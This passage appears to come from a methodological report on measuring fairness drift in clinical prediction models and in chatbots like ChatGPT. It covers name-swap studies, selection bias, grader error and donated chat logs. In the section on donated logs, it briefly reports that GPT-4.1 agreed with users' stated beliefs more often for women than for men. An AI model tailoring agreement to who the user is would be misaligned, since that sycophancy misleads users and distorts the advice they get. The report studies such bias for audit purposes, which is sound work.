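Roy and colleagues show how a tool that has to pick one cause can fail. Their tool correctly distinguished a faulty model from faulty outcome labels in all 144 controlled tests. When both faults were present, it attributed the problem to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in 27. When the researchers gave it the wrong predictors to examine, it found no material problem in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12, although the model was at fault every time. Nothing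 in the output indicated that the tool had failed.

### A steady gap that hides two changes

The absence of an alarm can also be misleading. In year two at the clinic, the model flagged 72% of group B's 900 diagnosed cases. Suppose that in year three the model gets worse for B, catching 80% of severe cases instead of 90% and 40% of mild ones instead of 50%. Access to care also gets worse, so doctors diagnose all 500 severe cases but only 120 mild ones.

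The model now flags 448 of 620 cases (400 severe and 48 mild), which is again 72%. Nothing has changed in group A, so the measured gap is steady and no monitor of the gap will raise an alarm. Among all 1,000 cases in B, however, sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 60%, and 280 more people have gone undiagnosed.

Making the detector more sensitive would not help, because the quantity it tracks has not changed. The clinic would have to track the components of that quantity separately for each group, including the number of diagnoses, the share that are severe, testing rates, and sensitivity at each severity level. Here the fall from 900 diagnoses to 620 is the easiest sign to spot, and detecting it requires no estimate of the model's performance.

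## Auditing chatbots whose users select themselves

The clinic could count its diagnoses and look up each patient's group. An auditor of a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT usually can do neither. A bedtime story has no correct answer, and the company rarely learns whether the chatbot's medical advice helped anyone. Auditors therefore ask people or a second AI model to grade the responses, and the grader's mistakes affect the result. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of public chatbot logs, reports that blinded checks confirmed 81–92% of the outcomes that an automatic labeller had marked as present. The checks covered only positive labels, so they measured the labeller's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

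Users also decide whether to keep using the chatbot, what to ask and whether to share their conversations. Suppose 30% of newcomers in both groups get mostly poor answers, and everyone keeps using the chatbot except half of the poorly served users in group B. Among the remaining users, 30% of A and 15/85, or 18%, of B get poor answers, so the chatbot appears to serve B better. Continued use is a collider because group membership and the quality of the answers both affect it.

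### Three baselines for a chatbot

| Baseline | Population it represents | Drift it can detect | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of test prompts | The requests that the auditor chose, at the time of choosing | Changes in how the model handles those requests | Changes in users and in what they ask |
| Sample of real conversations | People who used the chatbot and whose logs the auditor may read | Any change in recorded conversations, whatever its cause | Changes among people who left, never joined or withheld their logs |
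| Paired prompts that differ only in a cue to the user's group | The senders of the original prompts, imagined with a different name or other cue | Changes in the model's reaction to the cue | Differences that come from what groups ask and how they write |

A fixed set of prompts can measure a fairness gap only if the prompts indicate the user's group or represent what different groups ask. Like the fixed set of patients in the diabetes study, it isolates changes in the model but becomes outdated. Developers may also train later models on the prompts if the set is public.

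A sample of real conversations reflects current users, but a change in the gap between groups could come from the model, the users or their requests. Pairing rules out differences in users and requests as causes within each pair. An auditor can build pairs from a fixed set or from a fresh sample, and this choice determines whether the average over all pairs stays comparable from one period to the next.

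### OpenAI's name study

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than people it might assess, such as job applicants. They built pairs from real requests, using first messages that paying ChatGPT subscribers had sent in English between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. For each message, they generated new responses as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The final set contained 1.1 million prompts, and they tested six models.

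Another model, GPT-4o, graded the responses. The researchers gave it a request and two responses without saying which name had produced which, and asked whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. They hid the groups because, when they had revealed them, the grader labelled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They also ran every comparison in both orders, because a grader may favour the first response.

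Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time for everybody, a quarter of pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the reverse. The study's measure therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

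net stereotype rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that reverse it

In this example the net rate is zero. The real model did respond differently to the two names on average, but changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference. Results from a small set of prompts can therefore depend on minor details of wording.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for story writing with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no statistically significant difference between groups in response quality. The researchers also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high as afterward.

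Human raters support these gender results well, as their average scores correlated at 0.86 with the grader's. For racial stereotypes, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian, 0.67 for Black and only 0.34 for Hispanic comparisons. A low measured rate for Hispanic users is therefore much weaker evidence of equal treatment than the same rate for women.

Rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a profile the user had written. A product update that moved names from profiles to memory could therefore double the measured rate without any change to the model. ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats, so if those chats were typical, a rate of 0.1% would affect at most 0.015% of all chats in this way.

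### The successor test

Monitoring a rate this low requires a large sample. By the earlier formula for sample size, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,000 pairs in each period, while a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. The GPT-5.6 system card (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes a later test with more than 600 harder prompts, which OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name in an opening greeting and then makes a request. GPT-4o still grades the responses, and OpenAI divides the score by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic.

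A fixed set of prompts chosen because an old model failed on them is good for checking whether those failures come back, but it can make a newer model look fairer than it is. Suppose both models have a net stereotype rate of 1% in ordinary use, and the old model's rate on the chosen prompts is 10%. If the new model's stereotypes appear on other requests, its rate on the chosen prompts might be about 1%. Dividing by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use gives the correct 1% for the old model, but only 0.1% for the new one. A fresh random sample of requests would reveal the error.

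*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites open-ended questions and keeps those that produce the most bias. The method is useful for finding faults, and its questions are more realistic than fill-in-the-blank templates. But the average result across these questions doesn't represent any population of users, because the questions were selected for producing bias.

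Analysts cannot simply join scores from different system cards into a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores on its tests of responses to harmful requests are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. It gives new scores for some earlier models, but only for their latest versions, which may differ from those OpenAI first released. An analyst who wants a fixed reference period needs the original versions as well.

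### A user base that changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male. Quartz reported that about 80% had typically masculine first names when the service launched. Among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025 (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). Users with typically feminine names still made up more than half in the first quarter of 2026, and their share was growing (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026).

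An average over all conversations changes with the mix of users, just as the clinic's measured sensitivity changed with the mix of diagnosed cases. If results stay the same within each name group, the average changes by the gap between the groups times the change in one group's share of conversations. Suppose 14% of answers are unhelpful for users with feminine names and 10% for users with masculine names, and every user has the same number of conversations.

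| | January 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with feminine names | 37% | 52% |
| Unhelpful answers, feminine names | 14% | 14% |
| Unhelpful answers, masculine names | 10% | 10% |
| Unhelpful answers, everyone | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Gap between the name groups | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gap between feminine names and everyone | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |

The chatbot has become neither worse nor fairer, and the direct gap between the groups stays at 4 points. But it seems slightly worse overall, and an auditor who compares women with the average user would report that it had become fairer. The average moves only a little, because a 15-point change in the user base can shift it by at most 15% of the gap, or 0.6 points.

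Changes in what people ask can matter more. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. Suppose a model's net stereotype rate is 1% for story requests and 0.05% for everything else. If stories rise from 2% to 6% of requests, the overall rate rises from 0.07% to 0.11%, an increase of more than half, even though the model has not changed. Pairing does not prevent this, because it holds the request constant within each pair but not the mix of requests across the sample. The auditor has to report each task separately or use a standard population to hold the mix constant.

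Some of the data for these audits are public. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers July 2024 to September 2026 and includes the share of messages on each topic from users with typically feminine and masculine names, but it excludes business accounts. The 2024 name study's baseline is narrower still, since its prompts came only from paying users writing in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English.

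### Inferring a user's group

OpenAI does not record users' gender. According to the data dictionary for its usage statistics, it counts a first name as feminine or masculine only if more than 95% of people with that name are one gender, and it calculates gender shares from those names alone. Its June 2026 maps also left out countries where it could classify fewer than half of active users' names.

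These rules make the labels more accurate but add another layer of selection. The 52% share of women describes only users with clearly gendered names that appear in the reference lists. If such names covered 70% of users, the share of women among all users could be anywhere from 36% to 66%, even if every label were right. ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. If the lists cover names there less well, the share of users missing from a gender comparison will change over time.

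Labelling errors also depend on who uses the service. Take a name that belongs to women 95% of the time. Out of 100 people with the name, 95 are women and 5 are men. If men are four times as likely as women to use the chatbot, there will be 20 male users for every 95 female ones, so only 83% of users with that name are women. For a name that is 95% masculine, 99% of users are men. Suppose the true gap in unhelpful answers is 4 points. The measured gap is then:

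4 × (0.826 − 0.013) = 3.25 points

Once women use the chatbot as much as men, both labels are right 95% of the time and the measured gap is 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6 points. The gap appears to grow because the labels have become more accurate. Most names that pass the rule are more one-sided than the one in this example, so the real effect should be smaller.

Dialect causes a different problem, because it may itself affect the response. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of requests well if they are in standard English and 80% if they are in a dialect. Groups A and B are the same size, and use the dialect in 10% and 60% of their requests. The chatbot then answers 89% of A's requests well and 84% of B's, a gap of 5 points. An auditor who assigned every dialect request to B and everything else to A would report 90% for A and 80% for B. The gap doubles because the auditor has identified B by the feature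 that causes the poor answers, and has counted B's other requests as A's.

A name-swap test, by contrast, correctly measures how the model reacts to the name "Ashley", whether or not a real user called Ashley is a woman. Labelling errors matter only when someone uses that result to make a claim about women.

The cue an auditor uses to signal a demographic group can change the finding. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six model families, summarises two relevant results. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed responses in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and direction of a bias could depend on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the name in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after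 correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as the demographic effects. A monitor that changed its cue or answer format between periods could therefore report drift that came entirely from the change in the test.

### Outside audits and donated logs

Outside auditors usually send prompts through an API, a programming interface that gives direct access to a model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that benchmark scores obtained this way are a poor guide to the chatbot people use. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a model with no user history responded differently to the same prompts than real users' personalised ChatGPT or Gemini sessions did. An API audit thus represents something like a first-time user with no profile.

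Studying real users avoids this but reintroduces self-selection. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how companion chatbots and GPT-4.1 respond to different groups of users. When users expressed a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women more often than with men, by 19 percentage points. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and they required a minimum of only 20 conversational turns per group. With 20 turns in each group, the difference would have a standard error of up to 16 points. Women and men may also have expressed different beliefs, so the gap does not show that the model reacted to gender.

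Several research teams now ask people to donate their chat histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used complete histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also reported their age and gender, removing the need to guess from names. But the volunteers all came from Clickworker, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had to be willing to sell their histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) also uses donated histories from those four countries and has the same main title as the paper by Chatterji and colleagues. It points out that people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini are missing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered histories from 300 users who had requested their data under European privacy law.

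The difference between donors and other users seems to vary. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 participants donated their logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they used chatbots intensively or had higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates the chance of donating together with the outcome being studied. The model can account for unrecorded influences on both, but only under strong assumptions about how those influences are distributed.

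*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found much smaller differences. Donors had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and non-donors 0.259, and the two groups were similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country. But both groups came from a pool of established ChatGPT users that the researchers had already selected, so the comparison covers only the last step of selection.

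Complete histories donated in 2026 include responses from years ago, but they come only from people who kept using the service. A 2023 baseline drawn from them leaves out everyone who tried ChatGPT that year and gave up, possibly because of poor answers. Public collections have their own filters. The criteria in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* kept 80.4% of ShareChat and 66.5% of WildChat, so an analyst who switched from one to the other partway through a series would change the baseline population twice, through the source and through the filter.

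### Whether paired prompts are realistic

Critics can object that paired prompts test situations few users are in. Most ChatGPT conversations in 2024 did not include a name. Swapping the name may also turn a common request into one that hardly anyone with the new name would send. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups write about different topics in different styles, and that swapping names cannot detect any resulting bias. They cite a study in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as having limited English or less education. In the dialect example, swapping names would reveal no gap, although group B's rate of good answers is 5 points lower.

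Only a pair of prompts that differ just in the user's name holds the request constant. In ordinary logs, women and men may receive different career advice because they asked different questions. If the advice changes within a pair, the name caused the change. Like testing a software update on the same patients, this establishes a cause without representative users. How often the problem occurs still depends on how many users send such requests and how often the model receives a cue such as a name.

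An auditor can make pairs more realistic by starting from each group's own requests and varying the cues that its members actually give, including dialect. To separate the model's part in drift from the users' part, the auditor then needs stored prompts from both periods and access to both versions of the model. Suppose the old model shows a gap of 2 points on the old prompts and 5 on the new ones, while the new model shows 3 on the new prompts. The measured drift is 1 point, because the change in requests raised the gap by 3 points and the change in the model lowered it by 2. An auditor with only the two ordinary measurements, 2 points and then 3, would probably have blamed the new model for the increase.
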